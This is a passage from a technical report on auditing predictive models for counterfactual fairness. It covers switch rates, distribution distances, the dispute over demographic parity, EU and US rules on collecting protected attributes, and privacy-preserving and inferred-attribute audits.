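| Under 30 to over 30 | more than two priors, misdemeanour | 0.029 to 0.367 | 0.34 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | more than two priors, felony | 0.012 to 0.254 | 0.24 |
| Female to male | up to two priors, misdemeanour | 0.079 to 0.474 | 0.39 |
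| Female to male | up to two priors, felony | −0.063 to 0.310 | 0.37 |
| Female to male | more than two priors, misdemeanour | −0.356 to 0.066 | 0.42 |
| Female to male | more than two priors, felony | −0.408 to −0.020 | 0.39 |

The range for race is narrow for a reason that has little to do with the sampling method. The graph contains no causal path from race to the score, only hidden common causes, so changing race cannot change anyone's score. With $a_1$ for African-American defendants and $a_0$ for the others, the spurious effect then reduces to

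$$P(Y_{a_0} = 1 \mid a_1) - P(Y_{a_0} = 1 \mid a_0) = P(Y = 1 \mid a_1) - P(Y = 1 \mid a_0),$$

where $Y$ is the high score. This is the raw gap between the groups, which requires no causal model and is 0.254 in the records.

The ranges for age and sex better show what the method can do when the answer is uncertain. They are between 0.24 and 0.42 wide, and two of the four ranges for sex include zero. The other two have opposite signs. Being male would raise the probability of a high score for some women with few prior offences and lower it for some women with many, so an average over all women could hide both effects.

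The switch rate could be larger still, because these bounds limit only the net effect among people with the same record.

### Directions, ranges and the missing true rate

In the two audits of the Florida records, Valério and colleagues found that changing race would switch between 27 and 42 per cent of the relevant predictions, while Rho and colleagues report that COMPAS satisfies Kusner's criterion for race. They audited different predictors, but their graphs would have led to different conclusions even if they had audited the same one. Valério and colleagues let race affect the criminal record, so disparities that pass through the record count as effects of race. Rho and colleagues instead attribute the association between race and the record to hidden common causes, so none of the disparity counts as an effect of race.

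Rho and colleagues argue that an algorithm might infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against African-Americans. They argue that auditors should treat the spurious effect as unfair too, so they do not conclude that COMPAS is fair.

None of these audits gives the true switch rate for its model. The heart disease audit supports the more limited claim that, under two generators that work differently, the model detected less disease in patients presented as women and withdrew between 32 and 54 per cent of men's positive predictions. Those percentages are two estimates, and a third generator could give one outside that range. For the heart surgery patients, the generators gave different results for which sex was at a disadvantage, so an auditor would have to justify the choice of which features sex affects before reporting even a direction.

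## Whether the measures apply to a model trained without the attribute

In the audits of court, census and heart surgery records, researchers computed switch rates for models that never received the attribute. By contrast, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, considered both the total effect and the counterfactual confusion matrix but judged neither feasible because their unaware and counterfactually fair models had no direct access to the protected attribute.

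### The study of educational data

Kim and Kim compared three kinds of model on benchmark educational datasets, including the Law School records: an "unfair" model that received the attribute, an unaware model, and a model built to satisfy Kusner's criterion. The third required a causal graph, which they estimated from the data with LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model).

LiNGAM uses the shape of the error distribution to determine the direction of each arrow in a causal graph. Suppose grades affect test scores linearly and the errors are not normally distributed. If an analyst regresses test scores on grades, the residual is independent of grades, but if she regresses grades on test scores, the residual still depends on test scores, which shows that the second direction is wrong. If the errors were normal, the residual would be independent of the predictor in both regressions, so they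 would not reveal the direction. LiNGAM also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. It outputs a set of linear equations as well as the graph.

In place of the two measures, Kim and Kim used two distances between distributions of predictions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the predictions in one distribution to turn it into the other. For single numbers, this means putting both sets in order and averaging the gaps between predictions of equal rank. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a function $k$ that gives the similarity of two predictions. With $P$ and $P'$ drawn independently from one distribution, and $Q$ and $Q'$ from the other,

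$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E\,k(P, P') + E\,k(Q, Q') - 2E\,k(P, Q).$$

It is zero if predictions are as similar across the two distributions as within them.

On the Law School data, the Wasserstein distance was 1.0340 for the unfair model, 0.4685 for the unaware model and 0.1290 for the counterfactual model. Leaving the attribute out reduced the distance by 55 per cent, and the counterfactual model reduced it by 88 per cent. This is evidence that leaving the attribute out was not enough, but it does not show that the other measures were unavailable.

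### What the formulas require

Neither formula requires the model to take the protected attribute as an input. For an unaware model $m$, each person contributes the two predictions $m(x_i)$ and $m(x'_i)$. The attribute is needed to compute the counterfactual features $x'_i$ from the recorded features $x_i$. In the red car example from Kusner and colleagues, the insurer knows only the car's colour, but changing a driver's race still changes the insurer's prediction. This change is the total effect of race.

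An auditor needs three things:

- each person's protected attribute in the audit data
- a counterfactual generator
- the ability to run the model on new features.

Lack of access to the model can prevent an audit even when the records are complete. If a company provides everyone's nationality and past fraud scores but doesn't let the auditor run the model, the auditor can compute the income Bob would have had as an immigrant, but not the fraud score he would have received.

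Kim and Kim had what they needed to apply the measures to the unaware model. Their datasets recorded the attribute, they had trained the models themselves, and LiNGAM's equations can serve as a generator. They could have calculated each student's error terms, changed the attribute, recomputed its descendants and run the model again.

If the attribute is independent of the background factors, the average total effect equals the difference in average prediction between the groups, so an auditor can calculate it from recorded groups and existing predictions alone. Under LiNGAM's assumptions, the two are equal whenever nothing in the graph causes the attribute.

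### What the claim gets right

Kim and Kim may have had in mind the "naive" generator, which changes only the attribute's own column. Every unaware model passes a test based on that generator, so they would be right to reject the test, but it does not measure the total effect.

The claim is more convincing for the counterfactual model. If the model uses only non-descendants of the attribute, its total effect and switch rate are zero by construction under the graph the developer used to build it, so readers could not use a published zero to judge whether the graph is right.

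The measures become informative again if the auditor uses a different graph from the developer's. Suppose LiNGAM finds no arrow from sex to test scores, so the developer uses test scores unchanged. Under an expert's graph that includes that arrow, the same model can have a total effect above zero. The result shows how much the model's fairness depends on leaving the arrow out.

*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (2023), which Kim and Kim cite for the two distances, also calls it infeasible to compare a person's prediction with the counterfactual one, but its reason is that nobody can observe the counterfactual person. This objection applies equally to models that receive the attribute, so it gives no reason to treat unaware models differently, though it is a reason to distrust generators.

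### Distances between distributions

An auditor can use the same distance to compare the scores of recorded groups, such as actual locals and actual immigrants. The auditor can also use it to compare counterfactual distributions, which are the scores everyone would get as locals and the scores everyone would get as immigrants.

Comparing recorded groups doesn't require a generator, but the audit data must include the attribute. The Wasserstein distance is zero only if both groups have the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity. Like the raw gap, the distance includes differences that the attribute did not cause.

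Ma and colleagues compare counterfactual distributions instead. They generate predictions under each value of race, measure the distance between the distributions for every pair of values, and average the distances. *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measure. Both teams scored an unaware model this way, and the calculation requires everything that the total effect requires.

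The distance between counterfactual distributions is still a different quantity, because it ignores which two predictions belong to the same person. If $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, then

$$|\mathrm{TE}_{\text{avg}}| \;\le\; W \;\le\; \mathrm{TE}_{\text{abs}}.$$

The upper limit holds because matching each person with their own counterfactual is one way of turning one distribution into the other, and $W$ is the smallest average change in predictions that any matching can achieve. The lower limit holds because moving predictions by an average of $W$ cannot change their mean by more than $W$. For the tax authority's scores, all three quantities are 0.2. For the lender with the income range, half the applicants get a loan in each world, so $W$ is 0 although every decision switches.

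For yes-or-no decisions, the distance $W$ always equals the absolute value of the average total effect, because two distributions of zeros and ones can differ only in their share of ones. An auditor who replaces the average total effect with $W$ therefore gets the same number without its sign.

The 0.1290 for Kim and Kim's counterfactual model is easier to explain as a distance between recorded groups than as a distance between counterfactual distributions. If the model used only non-descendants of the attribute, the counterfactual distance would be zero under its own graph. The distance between recorded groups would also be close to zero if those non-descendants were unrelated to the attribute, as LiNGAM's assumptions imply when nothing in the graph causes the attribute. Under this explanation, the 0.1290 comes from sampling error or from a mismatch between the assumed equations and the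 records.

Published distances are hard to compare across papers. The table gives Wasserstein distances for the Law School data. Where a paper tested several models built to be counterfactually fair, the last column gives the distance for one that follows Kusner's method.

| Source | Model with the attribute | Unaware model | Model built to be counterfactually fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | 1.034 | 0.469 | 0.129 |
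| Ma and colleagues | 65.7 | 10.1 | 0.019 |
| Tian and colleagues | 82.7 | 12.4 | 3.98 |
| *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* | 0.522 | 0.097 | 0.019 |

A Wasserstein distance normally has the same units as the predictions. In Ma's experiment, predicting the same grade for every student produced a typical error of 0.95, so changing race cannot have moved predictions by 65.7 on that scale, and the distance must have been rescaled somehow. The mean absolute total effect is easier to interpret, because a value of 0.1 means that students' predicted grades change by 0.1 on average.

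A small distance can also come from a poor model. In *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, an unaware model based on decision trees had a distance of 0.009, the same as the paper's proposed method. But the unaware model was less accurate than predicting the average grade for every student.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the same paper uses measures of inequality from economics, one of which is the Theil index. Each person gets a benefit of $b_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i + 1$, which is 2 for a false positive, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a false negative. If $r_i$ is this benefit divided by the average benefit, the index is

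$$T = E\,[\,r_i \ln r_i\,].$$

The formula does not contain the protected attribute, so an auditor could use it without demographic records. For the same reason, it cannot detect discrimination. With one false positive and one false negative among ten people, the index is 0.14 whether the person wrongly refused is a local or an immigrant.

### The dispute over demographic parity

If counterfactual fairness and demographic parity were equivalent, comparing recorded groups would be enough to test for counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter argue for the equivalence with two theorems in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*.

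According to one theorem, every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The proof assumes that the background factors are independent of the protected attribute, which means they have the same distribution in each group. Changing the attribute does not alter a fair predictor's output, so the output depends only on the background factors and its distribution is also the same in each group.

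The theorem fails without that assumption. In the version of the tax example where locals are older, $U$ averages 0.25 for locals and 0.20 for immigrants. The corrected score, income minus $0.2N$, is counterfactually fair but averages 0.75 for locals and 0.70 for immigrants. Silva points out that the theorem also does not extend to models with other features related to the attribute, or to path-dependent fairness.

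Rosenblatt and Witter note that the theorem provides a simple test where the assumption is reasonable, because a model that violates demographic parity cannot then be counterfactually fair. An auditor can use the test without a generator, but a model that passes may still be unfair.

The other theorem is that any predictor satisfying demographic parity can become counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. The proof defines each person's background factor as the predictor's output, and the new predictor simply outputs this factor. Changing the attribute does not change a background factor, so the new predictor's output stays the same.

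The lender approves half the locals and half the immigrants, so its decisions satisfy demographic parity. The proof would treat approval as a trait that Bob, who earns 0.9, keeps if he becomes an immigrant. But according to the income equation, he would then earn 0.7, and the lender would refuse him. Silva calls this mistake reification, because the proof treats a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause.

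Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given in advance. Their theorem applies when one has only a predictor and can choose the causal model. An auditor can't choose the causal model, because it is supposed to describe how people's incomes actually arise, so Silva is right about audits.

The possible error is large. One of Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmark methods rescales each person's score by their own group's average and spread, much as in Silva's counterexample. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between people's standing in one group and the standing they would have in the other. The difference between a person's two rescaled scores then has variance $2(1 - \rho)$, and its average size is

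$$\mathrm{TE}_{\text{abs}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{\pi}},$$

measured in standard deviations of the rescaled score. This is 0 if $\rho = 1$, 0.36 if $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.80 if $\rho = 0.5$. The distance between recorded groups is zero in all three cases, and the records cannot reveal $\rho$. Setting $\rho$ to 1 amounts to assuming that everyone would keep their rank.

### When a group measure can stand in

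Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, identify causal structures in which a particular group measure is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. Their definition, $f(X(a)) = f(X(a'))$, is for a model $f$ that receives only the features, so it applies directly to unaware models. They make three assumptions:

- **No outside causes.** Nothing causes both the protected attribute and the features, or both the attribute and the outcome.
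- **A purely spurious association.** Once the attribute is known, the features carry information about the outcome only through the part of them that the attribute does not affect.
- **Faithfulness.** No causal effects happen to cancel exactly.

The appropriate group measure then depends on how bias entered the data.

| Source of bias | Example | Equivalent group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether the police record a crime, but not whether someone commits it | Demographic parity |
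| Selection on the outcome | Sick people and people of higher social status are more likely to have the laboratory tests that put them in the data | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the features | A bank has data only on its customers, and both financial records and the protected attribute affect who becomes one | Calibration |

A counterfactually fair model can use only the part of the features that the attribute does not affect. In the crime example, this part is unrelated to race, so the predictions are too, and demographic parity holds. In the laboratory example, the selection of people into the data creates an association between social status and disease. The unaffected part of the features is then related to status, but only through the disease. Comparing people with the same diagnosis removes this association, so equalized odds is the right measure.

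Anthis and Veitch tested the theory on the Adult census data with an artificial protected attribute. They assigned the attribute to half the people and changed the recorded race of 80 per cent of that half to "Other". They then introduced each kind of bias separately and measured a predictor built to be counterfactually fair. The table shows the differences between the two groups.

| Bias introduced | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | Calibration difference |
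|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In every row, of the three measures, only the one that is appropriate in theory is close to zero. An auditor who used calibration on data with measurement error would have judged a fair model to be unfair. The experiment tests only whether a fair model passes, but an auditor also needs to know that an unfair model would fail.

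Whether the measures apply to a model trained without the attribute depends on faithfulness, which can fail when a developer trains a model to satisfy the group measure. Training brought the FlipTest hiring model close to equal hiring rates, yet 19 per cent of the women still received a different decision from their male counterparts. Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing group fairness methods to enforce counterfactual fairness, but such training could produce the kind of cancellation that their theorem rules out.

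The assumption of a purely spurious association also excludes many ordinary cases. Kusner and colleagues judged that race and sex affected all the law students' recorded features. If so, the assumption fails, because grades still help to predict results among students of the same race and sex. The theorem then does not justify using a group measure in place of a counterfactual one on the Law School data.

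### What each measure can deliver in the four cases

Leaving the protected attribute out of the model's inputs hinders an audit much less than leaving it out of the auditor's records. Suppose an auditor knows that someone earns 0.9 but not whether that person is a local or an immigrant. A local with this income would have earned 0.7 as an immigrant, and an immigrant with this income would have earned 1.1 as a local. The tax authority investigates incomes below 0.8, so its decision would change for the local but not for the immigrant. The auditor cannot tell which case applies, even with the correct income equation and full access to the model.

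| Where the attribute is missing | Average total effect | Mean absolute total effect and counterfactual confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| The model's inputs | Available. If the attribute is independent of the background factors, the raw gap in predictions is enough. | Available, if the auditor can run the model and has a generator that gives the right counterfactual for each person. |
| The audit data | Not available from those records alone. The auditor can link them to a register, or run the model on another dataset that contains the attribute. | The same options apply. Results from another dataset describe the people in it, who may differ from those the model normally assesses. |
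| Some people's records | Available for people with a recorded attribute. Applying it to everyone requires an assumption about the rest. | Available for the same people. If 80 per cent have a record and 10 per cent of them switch, the switch rate for everyone is between 8 and 28 per cent. |
| All records everywhere | Not available from records. Swapping names or stated identities can still show the average effect of the signal. | Not available from records. Swaps can show which decisions change with the signal, and an inferred attribute gives estimates that nobody can check against a record. |

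## Why auditors often lack the attribute: law and practice

Developers usually choose to leave nationality out of a fraud model, but when it is missing from the audit data, the cause is often a law or the caution of the people who must follow it. European Union data protection law restricts the recording of some protected attributes for any purpose. In the United States, lenders may not ask most applicants about race or sex, but they must ask applicants for a mortgage on their own home.

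### European Union law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids organisations from processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies, such as a person's explicit consent. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists the categories: health, genetic data, sex life, sexual orientation, race and ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, and biometric data that identify a person. Sex and age are not on the list, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply to them. Nationality is not listed either, although it can indicate ethnic origin. An auditor comparing men with women therefore faces less strict legal limits than one testing for racial discrimination.

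The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The original exception, Article 10(5), covered only the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or have them developed. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. According to the regulation's preamble, bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, such as a tool that scores applications for permits and licences.

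Anyone who relies on the exception must show that processing the data is strictly necessary and must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit the reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
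- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

A provider who wants to compute a switch rate has a good argument that it meets the condition about synthetic data, because a counterfactual generator has to learn from real records how the attribute is related to the other features. Synthetic records drawn from an already fitted model can only test fairness in the world that model describes.

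The deletion rule causes more difficulty, because an auditor who has deleted the records cannot rerun the audit with a different generator. In the hospital data, changing the generator reversed the direction of the apparent sex bias. The auditor should therefore run every planned generator and causal graph before the deletion date.

The ban on access by other parties affects outside auditors most. Article 4a authorises providers and users of AI systems, but not independent researchers, and a provider who relies on it cannot send researchers the records. The text is unclear on whether a contractor working on the provider's instructions counts as another party. The provider can still run the audit itself and publish the counterfactual confusion matrix, which contains only counts.

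Lawmakers disagreed about how strict the exception should be. National Law Review reports that two EU data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for the law to keep allowing such processing only where strictly necessary and to define its scope clearly. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the negotiators then reinstated the strict necessity standard, and the adopted text applies it to everyone who uses the exception. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

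The permission in Article 4a already applies, but the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine data for bias, start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

### What American lenders may ask

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars lenders, with a few exceptions, from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, but allows them to ask about immigration status.

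For home loans the rule is reversed. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask applicants for their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age when the loan is to buy or refinance their main home and is secured on it. The requirement doesn't cover home improvement loans, even when the same home secures them. Applicants may refuse to answer, but if they apply in person or by video, the lender must then note their ethnicity, race and sex from their appearance or surname, as far as possible. Mortgage records can therefore mix applicants' own answers with guesses by staff, and an auditor should check whether the results differ between the two.

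Wang and colleagues cite the CFPB's rules as a case where demographic information is completely unavailable. That is roughly right for credit cards and car loans but wrong for mortgages.

Some lenders to small businesses will also have to collect the ethnicity, race and sex of the owners. The CFPB narrowed this duty in May 2026. Its *12 CFR Part 1002* now excludes agricultural loans and merchant cash advances, among others, and no longer requires lenders to report prices or reasons for refusal. Lenders must comply by 1 January 2028. An outside auditor will be able to compare approvals in the reported data, but not interest rates.

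A lender that has the attribute may still be barred from using it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which revised the regulation in April 2026, keeps a ban on using any protected attribute except age as a variable in a credit scoring system. This rules out some corrections from earlier sections, including the tax example's corrected score, income minus $0.2N$, and the correction by Zhou and colleagues, because both need each person's attribute. An American lender could use the total effect to find that its unaware model is unfair by race and still not be allowed to deploy either correction.

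Article 4a would also make such a correction difficult in Europe. A score that subtracts the effect of ethnicity needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the model is in use, but the exception requires deleting the data once the bias is corrected.

### Collecting the attribute only for a test

Regulation B lets a lender ask about race or sex for a self-test, a voluntary study of its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender must tell applicants that they need not answer, that it is asking to monitor its compliance, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal.

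The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* makes the results of a lender's self-test privileged, so regulators and applicants generally cannot use them in a case under the Act. The lender must take corrective action if the test shows that a violation is more likely than not. The privilege covers only tests that produce new information, such as a survey of applicants or a trial with fictitious applicants. Like swapping the names John and Jennifer, comparing matched pairs of fictitious applicants does not measure the total effect.

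This rule does not protect a statistical analysis of existing loan files. A mortgage lender that calculates a switch rate from race data it already holds may therefore be producing evidence against itself, unless another privilege applies, such as attorney-client privilege. This gives a cautious lender a reason not to calculate the rate.

### Disparate impact after April 2026

Regulation B used to endorse an effects test, under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because it harmed one group disproportionately, whatever the lender intended. The April 2026 rule removed this test with effect from July. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a neutral criterion now breaches the Act only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected attribute.

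The CFPB argues that the Act contains no language about effects, and that earlier regulators relied on congressional committee reports instead. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for this Act. Americans for Financial Reform (2026), which opposes the change, objects that a lender can now defend a biased black-box algorithm by denying intent to discriminate. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued in October 2026 to challenge the rule. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second suit.

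Liability for discriminatory effects remains possible under some other laws despite the rule. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, and under the main federal law on employment discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois among the states whose authorities may still pursue such claims.

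Both counterfactual measures detect effects but not intent. If an unaware model refuses Bob a loan he would have received with a different national origin, the switch could come from a proxy someone chose deliberately or from income, which the lender included only to predict repayment. Under the old rule, a high switch rate could have supported a claim by itself, and the lender would have had to justify the policy. A claimant under the new rule also needs evidence of why the lender included the feature.

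The change may affect whether a lender can collect the attribute. The permission to ask about race covers only self-tests of compliance with the Act or Regulation B. If unequal effects no longer breach the Act, someone could argue that a study of effects alone is not such a test, so neither the permission nor the privilege applies to it. A lender could reply that it is looking for features that work as proxies, because using these deliberately is still illegal, but the rule's text doesn't settle the question.

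| Rule | Collecting the attribute | Using it in decisions | Using it for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, special categories | Only under an exception | Only under an exception | Only under an exception |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Allowed if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias | Not covered by the exception | Allowed under the six conditions |
| Regulation B, race and sex, most consumer loans | Forbidden, apart from self-tests and a few other exceptions | Forbidden | Allowed in a self-test |
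| Regulation B, race and sex, loans to buy or refinance a main home | The lender must ask | Forbidden | Allowed |

### What practitioners reported

The best-known studies of practitioners are older than these changes. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. They found that fairness tools usually assumed access to each person's demographic data, while many teams could collect such data only at a coarser level, if at all. A team might know a school's racial make-up but not any pupil's race. It could not then fill in a counterfactual confusion matrix, which requires each pupil's starting value of race.

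*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) reports semi-structured interviews about obtaining demographic data with 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or close to it. Some had no access to personal data of any kind, while others had a legal duty to collect demographic data and test for discrimination. A change in the law would not solve some of the problems that came up in the interviews, such as how to define the relevant social categories, how to obtain meaningful consent, and whether a private company should be guessing people's demographics at all.

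Neither study used a random sample, so the results cannot show what share of companies lack the attribute. They show that a lack of legal permission is only one of several obstacles. A company that may now collect ethnicity under Article 4a still has to choose the categories and persuade people to answer. Only 14 per cent of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta, according to a figure cited by Wang and colleagues.

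### The argument over collection

The case against collecting protected attributes is that a record of someone's religion or sexual orientation can leak, and that an organisation can use it to discriminate rather than to detect discrimination. A promise to use the data only for tests does not prevent a breach. People who have experienced discrimination also have good reason to doubt such promises, and when they refuse to give their data, the dataset becomes less representative.

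The argument for collecting the protected attribute is that discrimination continues whether or not anyone measures it. In the tax example, the unaware model gives immigrants higher fraud scores than they would get as locals, and an authority without nationality records cannot detect this. An organisation can also benefit from not collecting the attribute, because discrimination is hard to prove from records that omit it. The European Union partly accepts the argument for collection, calling bias detection a substantial public interest.

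Whether an audit justifies the risk of recording a protected attribute depends on the attribute. Most employers already know their employees' sex, so recording it for an audit adds little risk. A leaked list of employees' sexual orientations could put people in danger, so even a useful audit might not justify making one.

An audit can also use a sample instead of recording every customer's ethnicity. If 2,000 randomly chosen customers provide their ethnicity and 10 per cent of their decisions switch, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points either way. A bank with a million customers would gain little precision by holding the ethnicity of the other 998,000. The sample needs to include enough people from small groups, and volunteers may differ from other customers.

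### Audits in which the developer never sees the attribute

A trusted third party can hold the attribute so that the developer does not have to. If the third party also receives people's features and can run the model, it can do everything an ordinary auditor can, but it then holds a complete file on everyone.

The third party can manage with much less if a generator already exists. For each person, the developer works out what would happen if that person were a local and what would happen if that person were an immigrant, and sends both answers. The third party picks the one that matches its record and returns only the totals. With the tax authority's threshold of 0.8 and the four people from the earlier examples, the exchange looks like this:

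| Income | Decision | Result if the person is a local | Result if the person is an immigrant | Third party's record | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | do not investigate | switches to positive | stays negative | local | SP |
| 1.1 | do not investigate | stays negative | stays negative | local | CN |
| 0.7 | investigate | stays positive | switches to negative | immigrant | SN |
| 0.9 | do not investigate | switches to positive | stays negative | immigrant | CN |

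The totals are the same as in the original matrices, with a switch rate of 0.5. The authority has not learned anyone's nationality, and the third party has not seen anyone's income.

Encryption can remove the need to trust one third party. Let $A_i$ be 1 for a local and 0 for an immigrant. Let $d_i^1$ be 1 if the decision would switch for person $i$ as a local, and let $d_i^0$ be the same for person $i$ as an immigrant. The number of switches is

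$$\sum_i \big[A_i d_i^1 + (1 - A_i) d_i^0\big] = \sum_i d_i^0 + \sum_i A_i\,(d_i^1 - d_i^0).$$

The attribute appears only in a weighted sum, which two computers can calculate without either of them knowing any $A_i$:

1. Each person splits $A_i$ into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each computer. The arithmetic wraps around at a large fixed number, like hours on a clock, so one half alone reveals nothing.
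2. Each computer multiplies the numbers it holds by the developer's weights, $d_i^1 - d_i^0$, and adds up the results.
3. The two computers publish their sums, which together give $\sum_i A_i(d_i^1 - d_i^0)$.

For the four people this sum is 1 and $\sum_i d_i^0$ is 1, so there are two switches. The same method gives each cell of the matrix, and it gives both versions of the total effect if changes in score replace the zeros and ones. The method fails if the two computers share their numbers. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) used encrypted computation to train models and check them against group criteria without revealing anyone's protected attribute.

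The generator is harder to fit. The 0.2 in the income equation has to come from records that contain both nationality and income. Two computers can find average incomes by group from weighted sums of the same kind. But matching people by rank requires sorting within groups, and training a neural network on encrypted data takes far more computation. A generator fitted on another dataset avoids this, provided the same equations hold for the people in the audit.

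Published totals can also reveal an individual's nationality. A developer who requests the matrix for 1,000 people, and then for the same group with one person removed, can often work out that person's nationality from the difference. The third party can reduce this risk by limiting the number of requests or adding random noise to the counts. Noise that changes a count by five people hardly matters in a group of 10,000, but it makes the switch rate for a group of 20 useless.

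*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tests a more ambitious arrangement, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. In its example, a bank holds account histories, an employer holds incomes and a credit bureau holds risk indicators. Each organisation sends a processed version of its features to a central server, which makes the prediction. One trusted party holds the protected attribute. The others get only a sketch of it, a table of counts with random noise added, which helps them identify features that may depend on the attribute.

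On credit, health care and criminal justice data, the method cut the rate of flipped decisions by up to 98 per cent compared with other methods. This flip rate differs from the switch rate of the total effect. A policy divides the features into those that stay fixed, those that the attribute may legitimately influence, and forbidden proxies. The generator edits only the second group. Wasif and colleagues say they are not trying to identify causal effects, so Bob's income might keep its recorded value or change to one that no causal equation supports.

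Their privacy guarantee covers the sketch but not the rest of the training. Its strength is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)},$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise and $\delta$ is a small probability that the guarantee fails. With $\delta = 0.00001$, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 requires a $\sigma$ of about 4.8. In the procedure as they state it, the noise in each cell is then typically at least 4.8 times the size of the whole table, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A sketch with that much privacy would tell the organisations very little about which features depend on the attribute.

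American and European law treat these arrangements differently. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as reproduced in Justia's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* (2021), lets a lender authorise an independent third party to run a self-test, and under Regulation B the lender can show the results to an outside auditor without losing the privilege. A European provider who has collected ethnicity under Article 4a may not pass it on. The third party would have to collect it directly from people under another GDPR exception, such as explicit consent. If the provider split its own records between two computers run by others, a regulator would have to decide whether holding one half, which is meaningless without the other, counts as access.

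## Measuring with an inferred or partly recorded attribute

Secure ways of sharing the protected attribute only help if somebody has recorded it. If nobody has, or if auditors can't legally access the record, they usually infer the attribute from proxies such as surname and address. A wrong guess puts a person in the wrong group in both group and counterfactual measures, and in counterfactual measures it also makes the generator change the person's features in the wrong direction.

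### How wrong guesses change the switch rate

Suppose a lender approves everyone with an income of at least 0.8, and income is again 0.5 plus a background factor, plus 0.2 for locals. Bob, a local, earns 0.9. As an immigrant he would have earned 0.7, and the lender would have refused him. An auditor who wrongly infers that Bob is an immigrant calculates his background factor as $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ and his counterfactual income, as a local, as $0.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.1$. The lender approves both incomes, so the auditor's matrix does not count Bob's switch from approval to refusal.

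Wrong guesses can also create false switches. An immigrant who earns 0.9 would get the loan either way, but an auditor who mistakes her for a local calculates her counterfactual income as 0.7 and counts a switch.

| Income | Decision | Switches if the person is a local | Switches if the person is an immigrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | refuse | no | no |
| 0.6 to just under 0.8 | refuse | no | yes |
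| 0.8 to just under 1.0 | approve | yes | no |
| 1.0 or more | approve | no | no |

As before, let $d_i^1$ be 1 if person $i$'s decision would switch supposing that person is a local, and let $d_i^0$ be the same supposing an immigrant. If $A_i$ is the true attribute and $\hat{A}_i$ the guess, the error in the switch rate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SR}} - \mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{A}_i - A_i)(d_i^1 - d_i^0).$$

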